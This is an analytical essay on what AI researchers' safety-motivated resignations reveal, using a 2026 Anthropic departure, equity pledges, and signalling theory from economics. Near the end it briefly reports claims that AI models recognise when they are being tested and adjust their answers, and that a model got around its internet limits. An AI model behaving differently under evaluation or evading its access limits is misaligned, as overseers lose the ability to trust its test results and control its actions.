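Coxon had arranged a move from training models to researching how to make them safer, and he resigned a week after making it. The Free Press Journal reports that the move did not rid him of a "feeling of impending doom". By leaving, he gave up the chance to study Anthropic's newest models as a safety researcher there.

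The legal risk he took is hard to judge. Most of what he said in September was opinion, which is fairly safe. But in November he accused Anthropic of planning to start on self-improving AI as early as 2027. Repeating that could conflict with his confidentiality obligations if he learned it inside the company, but probably not if he inferred it from Anthropic's public statements.

The shares he kept from OpenAI made it easier to leave Anthropic, since losing $750,000 matters much less to someone who has several million dollars elsewhere, but we don't know whether he does. He seems to have worked at OpenAI for a little over two and a half years, while its valuation was rising extremely fast. Any shares he held in the spring of 2024 would, like Kokotajlo's, have multiplied in value by November 2026, when OpenAI's reported valuation was $1.25 trillion. But he may have received most of his shares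 later at a higher price, or sold some. According to NDTV, he hasn't disclosed how much OpenAI equity he holds or what it is worth.

Coxon said that the money barely affected his decision. That could mean he was so alarmed that the shares seemed trivial, that he was already rich enough not to need them, or both. We would have to know the size of his OpenAI holding to tell how much each contributed. Kokotajlo's case is easier to interpret because he told us what share of his family's wealth was at stake.

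Coxon's gains are also uncertain. His post reached a vast audience overnight, which nobody posting on X could count on, and he was soon giving interviews to Wired and CBS News. In an interview on the day of Anthropic's listing, published in The Standard as *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he said he was "very surprised by everything". He probably expected some attention, but far less than he got.

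Fame has also been hard on him. The AFP reporter who met him outside Anthropic's headquarters noticed him occasionally staring into space, though he said he felt fine. He said he now planned to work for a nonprofit, perhaps in safety research. Since he was still making plans more than two months after resigning, he probably didn't have a job lined up when he left.

### The shares he kept

On 9 November Coxon spoke at Stanford University with Rob Reich, a professor of political science there. Reich asked Coxon whether keeping his OpenAI shares might undermine his credibility on the dangers of AI. Coxon admitted that giving them up would help him take the moral high ground, but explained why he hadn't: "I like money, bro. I agree, it's blood money."

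When Reich pressed him, Coxon said more seriously that he would donate the shares "if I thought for a moment" that doing so would change anything. Reich suggested that donating them would give him more moral authority. Coxon agreed, but said Reich could also stop asking the question. Reich called that a dodge, and Coxon said "Yeah".

The conversation was embarrassing, but it should not change our view of Coxon's resignation very much. Anyone who had read his interview with Mills in September already knew that he still owned the shares. Only his attitude to them was new, and it slightly strengthens the case that leaving Anthropic was a sacrifice. He cares about money enough to say so in front of an audience when it made him look bad, so he presumably minded losing his Anthropic equity.

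It does show a limit to what he was willing to give up. He was prepared to forgo shares he had not yet received, but not to part with shares he already owned, even though he thought OpenAI was gambling with people's lives. Many people find it harder to give up something they have than to pass up something they might get. Still, if he had given away the shares he owned when he resigned, we could be more confident that his concern was strong.

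He defended himself by arguing that donating the money would achieve nothing. That might have been true of the direct effect on OpenAI, which would be just as valuable if a charity owned his shares. But a donation would presumably have affected his audience, since people were judging his argument partly by whether he profited from the company he criticised.

At the same event Coxon said he was not sure he had been right to resign. He had "not been convinced" that he wouldn't have more impact by staying at Anthropic and doing safety research. He also said, "Maybe I'll go back."

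Coxon was wondering whether leaving was the best way to reduce the danger of AI, though NDTV pointed out that he hadn't changed his mind about the danger itself. He had expressed doubts about leaving before. When asked in September whether his former colleagues should follow him, he said he didn't necessarily think "leaving and abandoning" the companies was the answer, and suggested that those who stayed should push harder from within.

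His remark about going back affects our estimate of how much he gave up on balance. If he thought in September that an AI company would hire him again, he was risking less of his career than someone who expected to leave the industry for good. He is trained in one of the industry's scarcest skills, so being rehired was plausible. But a company might hesitate to rehire a man who had told millions of people that it was gambling with their lives. We don't know what he assumed, and he may not have thought about it much.

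### The pledge to give the shares away

People on social media ridiculed Coxon's answer to Reich. According to The Standard, he reversed course "a few days later" and pledged to donate the full value of his OpenAI shares to AI safety organisations. He didn't say which ones. He must have made the pledge between 10 and 19 November, because Zvi, who writes a weekly AI newsletter, included it in his news on the morning of Anthropic's listing.

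The pledge covers the whole value of the shares and restricts the money to one cause, but Coxon has apparently given no date. OpenAI is still private and hopes to list in 2027. Until it does, he may need its permission to sell or donate the shares, and it once refused permission to another former employee who wanted to donate theirs. Nothing in AFP's account suggests that the promise is legally binding.

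Anthropic's seven founders have made a similar promise to give away 80% of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the listing price. Infobae found in the company's filings that the pledge is voluntary and revocable and has no timetable. The founders can also meet it by paying the money into their own foundations, or into funds that pass it on later, so it may not reach a working charity soon. Coxon's pledge sounds stricter, because he promised to give everything to organisations that work on AI safety. But an outsider should treat both as statements of intent until the donors hand over the money.

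*Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026), an article in the Turkish newspaper Takvim, lists Coxon among people connected with Anthropic who have made giving pledges. The article is mainly about Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate at least 10% of their income for life. It isn't clear whether Coxon is a member or whether the newspaper meant his promise about the OpenAI shares. If he had already promised 10%, the new pledge would cost him a little less than it seems.

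Membership of an organisation such as Giving What We Can does not prove good character. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was member number 1,888 until a court convicted him of fraud and the organisation removed him.

Coxon's pledge seems to be weaker evidence of his sincerity than his resignation. Nobody pressed him to resign in September, and he was not well known, so he could have stayed at Anthropic without damaging his reputation. By the middle of November, people were mocking him for keeping his OpenAI shares, and Reich had told him publicly that keeping them weakened his case. Pledging the shares offered him an escape from that criticism, which made up for part of what he gave up.

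Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the shares are worth $5 million and that Coxon would have paid $2 million to end the ridicule and have people take him seriously again. Then the pledge has a net cost of $3 million. If he would have paid $5 million, it has no net cost, and someone who was barely worried about AI might have made it too. An outsider knows neither figure, so it would be wrong to treat the pledge as equivalent to the same gift made unprompted. It would also be wrong to dismiss it, because plenty of people put up with mockery to keep a fortune.

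His change of mind can also be read more charitably. Coxon told Reich that he would give up the shares if it would change anything. The reaction to his answer showed him that it would, because his listeners were talking about his money instead of AI. Someone who cared mainly about getting his message across would then donate the shares, but so would someone who cared mainly about his image, so we can't tell from his behaviour which mattered more to him.

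If Coxon carries out the pledge, it will remove one reason for doubting him, because he will no longer gain from a rise in the price of the shares he gives away, even if he does so reluctantly. That would settle Reich's question about whether he had a financial interest in OpenAI. A small complication is that until he hands over the money, a higher valuation for OpenAI means more money for the causes he supports. He also hopes to work for a nonprofit, possibly in the same field as the organisations that will receive the money. There is no sign that he plans to fund his own job, but naming the recipients would help.

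### Leaving for something better

Coxon had also left OpenAI earlier in 2026. He has said he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for putting safety first. His motive was similar, but that move was probably not a sacrifice, since it gave him a new salary and the promise of new shares. His two departures illustrate how little we can learn from knowing that someone left over safety if we don't know where they went next.

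Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 was more like Coxon's first move than his second. He publicly accused the company of neglecting safety, and two weeks after resigning he joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research. Anthropic was then worth about $18 billion. Between then and Anthropic's listing, its valuation grew about eightyfold and OpenAI's about sixteenfold. Individual shares rose less, because both companies issued many new ones, but anyone who moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024 and stayed has probably done extremely well.

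Leike couldn't have known this at the time, so the money he may since have made isn't evidence about his motives. But he must have known he could get another good job. His criticism may even have helped him, because Anthropic presented itself as the more careful company. None of this suggests he was insincere, since someone who thought OpenAI was neglecting safety would naturally want to work for a competitor that seemed to take it seriously. But a researcher with only mild concerns could also have been happy to move, so the move alone doesn't show how strong his concerns were.

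Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in the same week and praised the company when he did. By June he had founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within three months. Investors reportedly valued it at $32 billion in April 2025, though it had released no product. Sutskever was one of the most famous AI researchers in the world, and few other people could have raised so much, but his company shows that investors will pay for a reputation for caring about safety.

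Several other former insiders have found investors since then. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, raised about $2 billion for Thinking Machines Lab in July 2025, at a valuation of $12 billion. In January 2026, Humans&, a start-up whose founders included former staff of Anthropic and xAI, raised $480 million when it was a few months old. These founders were not warning the public about AI when they left, but their success shows what a senior researcher can expect to get by leaving.

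Rivals also pay well. Sam Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta disputed that such offers were common, but it was clearly paying enormous sums. California makes it easy to accept a rival's offer, because its courts refuse to enforce most contracts that forbid staff to join a competitor.

People who leave can sometimes also sell their shares. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a $500 billion valuation. Not everyone can take part in these sales, as Ho found, but someone who sold in 2025 could afford to resign and speak freely.

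Mills contrasted Coxon with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after their stock had vested. The contrast is fair, but later grants may mean that a researcher who leaves after five years still gives up more unvested shares than Coxon did, though she also keeps five years' worth of vested ones. Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic after nearly two years, so on a four-year schedule he would have kept almost half of his first grant and forfeited the rest.

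Because companies pay AI researchers so much, a person who leaves to warn the public gives up more than their old job. They could have left quietly for a rival, or founded a start-up, and become richer. Coxon had spent three years training some of the world's most capable models, and he could surely have found another company to pay him for it. If he now takes an ordinary salary at a nonprofit, he is giving up far more than the instalment of Anthropic shares he missed by two months. We can't estimate that loss because he didn't seek other offers, at least publicly.

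A resignation probably had a low or negative net cost if a better-paid job followed, even if the person forfeited millions in shares, and a high one if low-paid work or no work followed. Outsiders often have to wait months to learn what the person did next, and even then they are inferring what the person expected from what happened.

### The main cases compared

The table lists what is known about six people, with Coxon's resignation and pledge shown separately. Sutskever gave no public warning and is included for comparison.

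| Who | Loss known | Gain known | What outsiders cannot determine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google, 2023 | A part-time job | Freedom to discuss AI without considering Google | Whether he would have retired soon anyway |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Risked shares that he put at 85% or more of his family's net worth; kept them in the end | Freedom to criticise OpenAI, and a public audience | How likely he thought it that OpenAI would take the shares |
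| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Joint leadership of the Superalignment team | A research post at Anthropic two weeks later | What he forfeited at OpenAI, what Anthropic paid him, and when they first talked |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI, 2024 | His post as chief scientist | A start-up reportedly worth $32 billion within a year | How many unvested shares he gave up, and whether he had investors in mind |
| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind, 2026 | His job | Press attention | Whether he had unvested Google shares, and what they were worth |
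| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | All his Anthropic equity, two months before any of it vested; a new role in safety research | A vast audience for his post | The size of his Anthropic grant, the value of his OpenAI shares, and how much attention he expected |
| Jacob Coxon's pledge, November 2026 | None so far; he has promised the full value of his OpenAI shares | An answer to the people who mocked him | Who will receive the money and when, and whether he would have pledged it without the ridicule |

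## When cost shows that a warning is sincere

A sacrifice shows that a warning is sincere only if someone who didn't believe the warning would have refused to make the same sacrifice. In the 1970s, economists studying how employers choose between job applicants worked out when this condition holds.

### Why the cost has to divide people

An employer usually can't tell in advance how good an applicant will be, and asking doesn't help, because everyone will claim to be good. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) explained how a qualification could solve this problem even if it taught students nothing useful. He imagined two kinds of worker, one worth 1 to the employer and the other worth 2. Each unit of education costs the weaker worker 1, in money and effort, and the stronger worker half as much.

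Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A weaker worker who studied would earn 2 and spend 1.5, so she does better skipping education and earning 1. A stronger worker spends only 0.75 and keeps 1.25, so he studies. The employer finds that every graduate is worth 2 and has no reason to change what it pays. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would separate the two groups equally well. Below 1, the weaker workers would study too, and above 2, the stronger ones wouldn't study either.

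The qualification is informative because it costs the two kinds of worker different amounts. If it cost them the same, they would all make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

Resignations can fit this rule even when two colleagues with identical contracts would forfeit identical shares, because Spence counts psychological costs as well as money. An employee who thinks her work could help to kill everyone bears a psychological cost for staying that her untroubled colleague doesn't, so leaving has a lower net cost for her. If that psychological cost is left out of the calculation, the same difference can be described by saying that both colleagues face the same net cost but the alarmed one is willing to bear more.

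Spence was writing about people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, so others have to rely on the cost of their signals instead. This describes Coxon, whom few people had heard of before September 2026, much better than Hinton. Strangers could judge Hinton by decades of public work, so his credibility depended less on what he gave up.

Employers eventually see how well the graduates they hire perform, and can correct a mistaken belief about what a degree indicates. But the public seldom finds out whether a person who resigned was sincere, so it can misread resignations for years.

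### What words can convey without a sacrifice

A statement can be informative even if it costs the speaker nothing. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a company deciding whether to give a new employee, Sally, a demanding job or an easy one. If she would be happiest in the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie about it, and the company can ask her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it regardless, she will claim high ability whether or not she has it, and her answer is useless.

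Most real speakers fall somewhere between these extremes. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) analysed speakers who share some but not all of their listeners' interests. They showed that such a speaker will reveal only roughly what she knows, and that she can reveal more as the two sides' interests become more similar.

For example, suppose an employee's real worry about AI lies somewhere between 0 and 100, and listeners have no idea where. She wants them to think she is 10 points more worried than she is, perhaps because alarm attracts attention. If they believed any number she gave, she would add 10. Once they learned to subtract 10, she would add 20, so they can't trust an exact number from her.

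Two vague statements can still be credible, though. Suppose listeners take "I'm worried" to mean a level of worry between 30 and 100, or 65 on average, and "I'm not very worried" to mean a level between 0 and 30, or 15 on average. If her real worry is 20 and she wants them to think it is 30, saying she isn't very worried leaves their estimate 15 points lower than she wants, but saying she is worried makes it 35 points higher than she wants. She therefore tells the truth, because the only exaggeration available is too large.

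The line falls at 30 because someone whose worry is exactly 30 wants listeners to think it is 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65. If the employee wanted to seem 25 points more worried than she was, the line would fall to 0, so everybody would say they were worried and listeners would learn nothing from it.

The old suspicion that AI companies exaggerate danger to advertise their products implies that their employees have a strong bias of this kind. Someone who gives up her shares, as Coxon stressed to Mills, no longer has that reason to exaggerate, so her later statements are more informative even if she lost little by leaving. But leaving can introduce a new bias, for example if she joins a charity that raises more money when people are frightened of AI.

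*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* observes that most theories of communication assume that speakers either can withhold information but not lie, or can say anything. AI researchers are somewhere in between. If one invented an accident at her company, former colleagues could contradict her, but nobody can check how frightened she is. A sacrifice is therefore most useful as support for claims about the speaker's own beliefs.

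### When a resignation separates the sincere from the insincere

Suppose, again with invented figures, that an AI company employs two researchers. One is seriously alarmed and would pay up to $2 million to leave and warn the public. The other is an opportunist who isn't worried about AI but would like to be famous for his courage, and he values the attention at $0.5 million. The net cost here includes only what both researchers would lose or gain alike, such as shares and a new salary, so it leaves out the attention, which we can treat as the opportunist's motive.

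Suppose an alarmed researcher and an opportunist would each forfeit $1.7 million in shares by leaving, and neither has another job to go to. The alarmed researcher leaves because speaking freely is worth more than that to her. The opportunist stays because the attention he would get is worth much less to him than the shares. An outsider who knows all this can tell that the one who left is sincere.

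Now suppose that both have offers from a rival company that would make up $1.5 million of the loss. The net cost falls to $0.2 million, and both leave. Each still forfeits $1.7 million, but an outsider can no longer tell from their resignations which of them is alarmed.

A resignation distinguishes the two researchers only if its net cost is more than the attention is worth to the opportunist ($0.5 million in this example) and less than the alarmed researcher would pay ($2 million).

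| Shares forfeited | Value of the new job | Net cost | Who leaves | What an outsider learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0.3m | None | $0.3m | Both | Nothing |
| $0.6m | None | $0.6m | The alarmed researcher | The leaver is sincere |
| $1.7m | None | $1.7m | The alarmed researcher | The leaver is sincere |
| $1.7m | $1.5m | $0.2m | Both | Nothing |
| $6m | $5m | $1m | The alarmed researcher | The leaver is sincere |
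| $2.5m | None | $2.5m | Neither | Nothing |

A researcher who gives up $0.6 million with no job lined up is therefore more convincing than one who gives up $1.7 million and recovers most of it. The last row shows that an alarmed person may stay because she can't bear the loss. If share prices rise quickly, resignations may become rarer even as employees grow more worried.

Real people vary in how alarmed they are, and some opportunists would value fame at much more than $0.5 million. An actual resignation therefore makes sincerity more likely but doesn't prove it. A higher net cost is also more informative than the example suggests, because someone who leaves at a net cost of $1 million shows that leaving to speak was worth at least that much to her.

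### Sunk costs and staked reputations

Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) distinguishes two ways a government can make its threats credible to other countries. It can sink costs, for instance by mobilising troops, which is expensive whatever happens next. Or it can tie its hands by making the threat publicly, so that its own citizens will punish it if it backs down.

A resignation is mainly a sunk cost. Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by leaving, and he won't get them back even if his warning proves right or he changes his mind. His later promise to donate his OpenAI shares is closer to tying his hands, since he loses nothing until he either donates the money or publicly breaks his word.

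In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this creates a greater risk of war. He found it puzzling that real governments sometimes seem to bluff. Tying one's hands probably works less well for a donation pledge than for a military threat. If a rival challenges a government's threat, everyone soon sees whether the government backs down, but if a pledge has no date, there is no point at which the donor has clearly broken it.

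Someone who resigns could also stake her reputation on a specific prediction that people can check. Coxon's post did little of this. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, so if we are all still alive in 2030, he can reasonably reply that it could have happened. He staked more of his reputation on his own conduct, because he would look foolish if he returned to the kind of company he had denounced.

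Some of the cost of leaving also arrives later, as a lower salary every year. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, calls these installment costs and points out that they are less convincing if the person can stop paying them. If Coxon takes a modest salary at a nonprofit, outsiders should count the future loss only to the extent that they expect him to stay. His remark that he might go back makes this harder to judge.

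CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, has applied these categories to AI policy, treating a developer's public promise to test its models as tying hands and its investment in testing facilities as a sunk cost. A company may be able to do either for commercial reasons, so the question about hidden benefits applies to companies as well.

### How the signal fails

The most common problem is probably a gain that outsiders don't know about. Spence noted that education might bring other rewards, such as status, which must be added to the wage to predict who will study. Resigning can bring other rewards too. A researcher may have an unannounced job to go to, may be leaving just before her manager dismisses her, or may enjoy hurting a boss she dislikes. If revenge is worth $1.5 million to her, it offsets as much of the $1.7 million as the job offer did, but there is no contract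 for a journalist to find.

Listeners can also misjudge how much a speaker lost. When Kokotajlo described the equity he had given up, one participant in the discussion that simeon_c started guessed that he meant unvested shares, which he would have lost simply by quitting. The guess would have been right about most companies but was wrong about OpenAI, so his refusal was a much stronger signal than the participant thought.

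An opportunist benefits more when the public overestimates what he gave up. Suppose he forfeits shares worth $0.3 million, but the press believes they were worth $3 million. He leaves because he values the attention more than the shares, and the public credits him with a $3 million sacrifice that he would never have made. The exaggerated reports may also bring him more attention, giving him another reason to leave and a reason not to correct them.

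The third difficulty is that the same loss matters less to a richer person. Losing $1.7 million would take 85% of the savings of someone with $2 million, but less than 2% of the savings of someone with $100 million. The richer person might happily spend that much on a reputation for integrity, just as rich people pay to put their names on buildings. Kokotajlo's figure of 85% is therefore more informative than TIME's figure of $2 million. Rich people can be just as sincere, but they have to give up more before an outsider can tell.

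### Paying people who leave

Proving sincerity through sacrifice is wasteful. If the two kinds of worker in Spence's example are equally common and nobody studies, the employer pays everyone 1.5, which is more than the 1.25 that the stronger worker keeps after paying for education. Alarmed researchers also have to give up money to be believed, and those who can't afford to may say nothing, so some people have suggested that donors cover part of the loss.

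In 2024, simeon_c asked whether funders could give Kokotajlo money or "social reward", partly to thank him and partly to encourage other safety researchers not to sign exit agreements. Repaying everything he had given up seemed too much for funders. Another participant pointed out that people who left later might be less willing than Kokotajlo to make such a sacrifice, so a fund could be worthwhile even if his own decision had not been.

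*AI and integrity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposed that donors cover half of what whistleblowers lose. The post argued that sums of $500,000 or more motivate people, who had expected to spend the money on retirement, a house or their children's schooling. Whistleblowers would then take "a hit but not a huge one".

Repayment weakens a person's signal only if they expected it when they acted. Kokotajlo had already refused to sign when the discussion began, so a gift afterwards would not have weakened his signal unless he had expected one. But simeon_c hoped to set a precedent, and a gift to Kokotajlo could have weakened the signals of people who refused later, knowing that he had been repaid.

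A promise of repayment can change who resigns. In the earlier example, if donors agree in advance to cover half of the $1.7 million loss, the net cost falls to $0.85 million. A researcher who would pay at most $1 million to speak can now afford to leave, while the opportunist still stays. The opportunist leaves too once donors cover more than about 70%. At 80%, for example, the net cost is only $0.34 million.

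A fixed percentage works badly for smaller losses, though. Half of $0.8 million is $0.4 million, which the opportunist would willingly pay. Donors would do better to repay only the part of each leaver's loss above $0.6 million, like an insurance policy with an excess. The leaver would then lose slightly more than fame is worth to the opportunist, however valuable her shares were. In practice the fund would have to guess that amount, and it would need to be higher for richer people.

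More people could speak under such a scheme, but we would learn less from each resignation about how strongly the person felt. A researcher who forfeits $5 million of shares but expects to lose only $0.6 million overall shows only that leaving to speak is worth at least $0.6 million to her. I think this would usually be a good trade, because ten former employees who can describe a company are likely to be more useful than one who has proved beyond doubt that she is worried about it.

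Donors should also be careful not to repay only people who criticise a company, because that gives everyone a reason to criticise it. The proposal for Kokotajlo avoided this by rewarding people for refusing to sign the agreement, so someone who refused and then praised OpenAI would also have qualified.

One participant thought it might be better to fund legal action against OpenAI. A ruling that the company couldn't take vested shares from people who refused to sign would protect every former employee, including those who had never heard of the fund, without rewarding OpenAI for the threat. OpenAI's retreat in May 2024 had much the same effect, so refusing to sign is now weaker evidence of concern.

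Quek describes another arrangement, in which a person pays a cost immediately and can recover it later by keeping a promise. For example, a fund could repay researchers after they had stayed out of AI companies for three years. This would make their promise to stay away more believable. It would be weaker evidence that they are alarmed, because an opportunist could also wait three years for the money.

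### Why sincerity is not accuracy

Even a perfect costly signal shows only what the speaker believes. Christians and their critics have debated this for centuries in the case of martyrs. The English clergyman William Paley argued in *A View of the Evidences of Christianity* (1794) that the first witnesses to the Christian miracles accepted lives of danger and suffering because of what they reported. He reasoned that people don't usually endure such things for a story they know to be false, so the apostles must have believed it.

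To get from their belief to the truth of the story, Paley relied on the claim that they had seen the events themselves. Someone who dies for a doctrine she learned from her parents may be sincere and still be wrong, because she was never in a position to check it. Someone who reports what happened in front of her is less likely to be mistaken, so ruling out a lie gives us much more reason to believe her.

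In *The Antichrist*, written in 1888, Friedrich Nietzsche denied that a martyr's death shows anything about the truth of a cause, and he thought martyrs had done harm by making bad ideas attractive. He was clearly right about doctrines, since people have died for religions that contradict each other. His objection is weaker against eyewitness reports, but Paley's argument still depends on whether the apostles saw what the texts describe, whether they interpreted it correctly, and whether later writers recorded it accurately.

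Warnings about AI contain both kinds of claim. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* reports Coxon as saying that AI models now recognise when researchers are testing them and take this into account in their answers, and that this had become routine in his work. He was in a position to see this, so if he is sincere, it is probably true, or at least the models behaved in a way that an experienced researcher would describe like that. His sincerity does much less to establish that AI could kill everyone within a few years, because that is a prediction about something no one has observed.

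Suppose, using rough, invented numbers, that an outsider initially thinks there is a 60% chance that a researcher is sincere, and that her resignation raises this to 95%. She claims that a safety test failed at her company. The outsider thinks there is a 95% chance that this is true if she is sincere, and keeps his own guess of 20% if she isn't. Her resignation then raises his estimate of the chance that the test failed from 65% to 91%.

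Now suppose that she predicts an AI catastrophe within ten years, and that the outsider would have put the chance at 20% without her. Because she is an expert, he would raise this to 25% if he were sure she was sincere. The same resignation then raises his estimate only from 23% to about 25%. It increases his confidence in her honesty by as much as before, but his main doubt was whether her prediction was right.

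Coxon also wrote of executives and senior researchers that "I hear the same people express fear privately", according to Axios. If he is sincere, he almost certainly heard them say so, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him. This counts against the idea that the public warnings are only advertising, but it doesn't show whether the fears are justified.

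People can draw the wrong conclusion from what they see at first hand. In 2022, Google dismissed an engineer after he called one of its AI systems sentient. He had talked to the system himself, which few of his critics had, and he seems to have believed his claim. Most experts thought he was wrong, because talking to a system is a poor way to find out whether it has feelings. His sincerity was good evidence of what the system had written to him, but not of whether it was sentient.

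Sacrifice might also make a person's later judgements less reliable. Someone who has given up a fortune for a belief may find it painful to admit that the belief was wrong, and her new friends and employers may hold the same belief. This is another reason not to treat the sacrifice as evidence for what she says years later.

Confidentiality obligations make all this harder because they tend to cover the specific observations for which sincerity matters most. David Robinson's account of the model that got around its internet limits is therefore more useful than a general warning. A reader convinced that Robinson is sincere can be fairly confident that something like this happened, and can judge for herself how dangerous it was.

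## Whether resignation selects the most alarmed speakers

The public mostly hears from the few people who resign from companies that employ thousands, so outsiders have to ask whether those few are typical. If those who resign are the most alarmed employees, their warnings could all be sincere and still mislead the public about what insiders in general believe.

Every employee has a resignation threshold, the level of alarm at which she would leave and speak. It depends on how much more she would lose than gain by resigning. Someone with millions of dollars in unvested shares and no other offers would have to be very alarmed to leave, while someone close to retirement might leave over a milder concern. If everyone had the same threshold, everyone who left would be more alarmed than everyone who stayed.

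### Why the most concerned people may leave first

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) is the classic account of how people respond to a failing organisation. Unhappy members can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. He argued that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, and the school loses the people who would have complained hardest. Loyalty slows this down because loyal members complain for longer before leaving.

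Departures also change the group that remains, as Yudkowsky (2007) pointed out in *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*. Physicists can cool a cloud of atoms by holding it in a trap slightly too deep for an average atom to escape. Occasionally a collision gives one atom enough energy to get out. It takes an unusually large share of the energy with it, so the remaining atoms are colder on average. Yudkowsky thought something similar happens when a cult's prophecy fails. The members with doubts leave, so the group becomes more fanatical on average even before anyone who stayed has changed her mind. The believers then argue only with each other, which may make them more extreme.

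In an AI company, the people who leave over safety are the alarmed ones, so their departures would make the remaining staff calmer. Yudkowsky's evidence was anecdotal, drawn from one cult member who left as soon as a flying saucer failed to land, the followers of the novelist Ayn Rand, and a mailing list he had belonged to. But the arithmetic behind the idea is sound, and the effect is large when many people leave a small group.

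Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) analysed a related problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several people could each take some action that affects everyone, such as publishing a dangerous scientific discovery. All want what is best for the world, but each makes some error in judging whether the action would help. Since any of them can act alone, the action happens if the person with the most favourable estimate supports it, and her estimate is probably too high.

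This can happen in small groups. Bostrom and his colleagues considered a harmful action, with a true value of -1, and assumed that each person's estimate of that value had a typical error of 1. With four people, there is about a 50% chance that at least one thinks the action is worthwhile and goes ahead. As a group grows, its highest estimate tends to get further from the truth, even though its average estimate tends to get closer.

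The same reasoning applies to AI companies, because any one employee can resign and warn the public. In a large enough company, someone will be extremely alarmed whether or not there is good reason to be.

### A worked example

We can score the true danger from AI as 0 if it is low and 1 if it is high. Each employee's alarm is the true score plus her own random error. The errors average zero and have a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of employees are within 1 point of the truth. Anyone whose alarm is above 3 resigns and warns the public.

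If the danger is low, an employee leaves only if her error is above 3, which has a probability of 0.135%. If the danger is high, she leaves if her error is above 2, which has a probability of 2.3%. An employee is therefore about 17 times as likely to leave when the danger is high.

Suppose an outsider knows only that someone has left a company of 1,000 people and issued a warning. If the danger is low, the chance that nobody leaves is 0.99865^1,000, or 26%, so the chance that at least one person leaves is 74%. If the danger is high, that chance is almost 100%. The departure is therefore only 1.35 times as probable if the danger is high as if it is low (a likelihood ratio of 1.35). An outsider who had put the chance of high danger at 20% should raise it to 25%.

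In a team of 20, a departure would be much more surprising. The chance that anyone leaves is 2.7% if the danger is low and 37% if it is high, which is about 14 times as likely. If someone leaves, the same outsider should raise his estimate of the chance that the danger is high from 20% to 78%.

| Number of staff | Expected leavers if danger is low | Expected leavers if danger is high | Chance that anyone leaves if danger is low | Chance that anyone leaves if danger is high | Likelihood ratio |
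|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 17 |
| 20 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 2.7% | 37% | 14 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 2.3 | 13% | 90% | 7 |
| 1,000 | 1.35 | 23 | 74% | Almost 100% | 1.35 |

(The figure of 1.35 appears twice in the last row by coincidence.)

The relevant group is everyone whose resignation would have caught the outsider's attention. If he would have noticed a warning from any employee of a leading AI company, that group contains thousands of people, and one warning tells him very little. If he decided years ago to trust one particular researcher's judgement, and she resigns, the first row applies.

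### Counting departures

An outsider can learn far more from how many people leave the company of 1,000. If the danger is low, he should expect one or two departures, and hardly ever more than four. If the danger is high, he should expect about 23, and rarely fewer than 13. Seven or fewer departures are more likely if the danger is low, and eight or more are more likely if it is high.

A lone departure can therefore be reassuring. The chance that exactly one person leaves is 35% if the danger is low, but only about two in a billion if it is high. An outsider who reads about one resignation and doesn't know whether there were others should become slightly more worried. If he then learns that nobody else left, he should become much less worried than he was before he read about the resignation.

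An outsider can learn little about the level of danger from how alarmed the leavers sound, even by interviewing all of them. Their average alarm is 3.28 if the danger is low and 3.37 if it is high, because people leave only when their alarm passes 3, and few go far beyond it. News coverage makes this worse by concentrating on the most dramatic departure, which a large company will have whether the danger is low or high.

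We can't apply these figures directly to a real company, because nobody knows the threshold. Suppose three of a company's 3,000 employees resign and warn the public. We would expect four departures if the threshold were 3 and the danger low, and also if the threshold were 4 and the danger high. The three departures fit both cases equally well, so we can't tell from them whether the staff are calm and willing to leave or frightened and reluctant to leave.

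Comparing one year with the next avoids some of this difficulty, because an unknown threshold matters less if it stays the same. A jump from 3 departures to 30 would be hard to explain unless people had become more alarmed or had less to lose by leaving. But thresholds have probably risen with share prices, so fear could be growing even if the number of departures stays steady.

An anonymous survey would avoid the threshold. If 50 randomly chosen employees reported their alarm honestly, their average would usually be within 0.3 of the true score, close enough to tell 0 from 1. No resignation, however costly, could provide as much information about what the staff as a whole believe.

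### Where the example is too simple

People's thresholds for resigning differ, so those who leave may not be the most alarmed. Suppose ten of the 1,000 employees are rich enough to leave once their alarm passes 1, while the other 990 leave only once theirs passes 3. If the danger is low, the expected number of departures is 1.6 from the ten and 1.3 from everybody else. The ten make up 1% of the staff but more than half of the expected departures. Those of the ten who leave have an average alarm of about 1.5, and roughly 60 of the colleagues who stay are more alarmed than that.

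A person's threshold also affects how much we can learn from her departure. If we pick someone in advance and she leaves, the likelihood ratio is about 3 if her threshold is 1 and about 43 if it is 4. Hinton gave up little by leaving Google, so his threshold was probably low, while Kokotajlo was prepared to lose most of his family's wealth, so his was probably high. Kokotajlo's resignation was therefore better evidence than Hinton's that something inside the company had alarmed a well-placed observer, although Hinton knew far more about neural networks.

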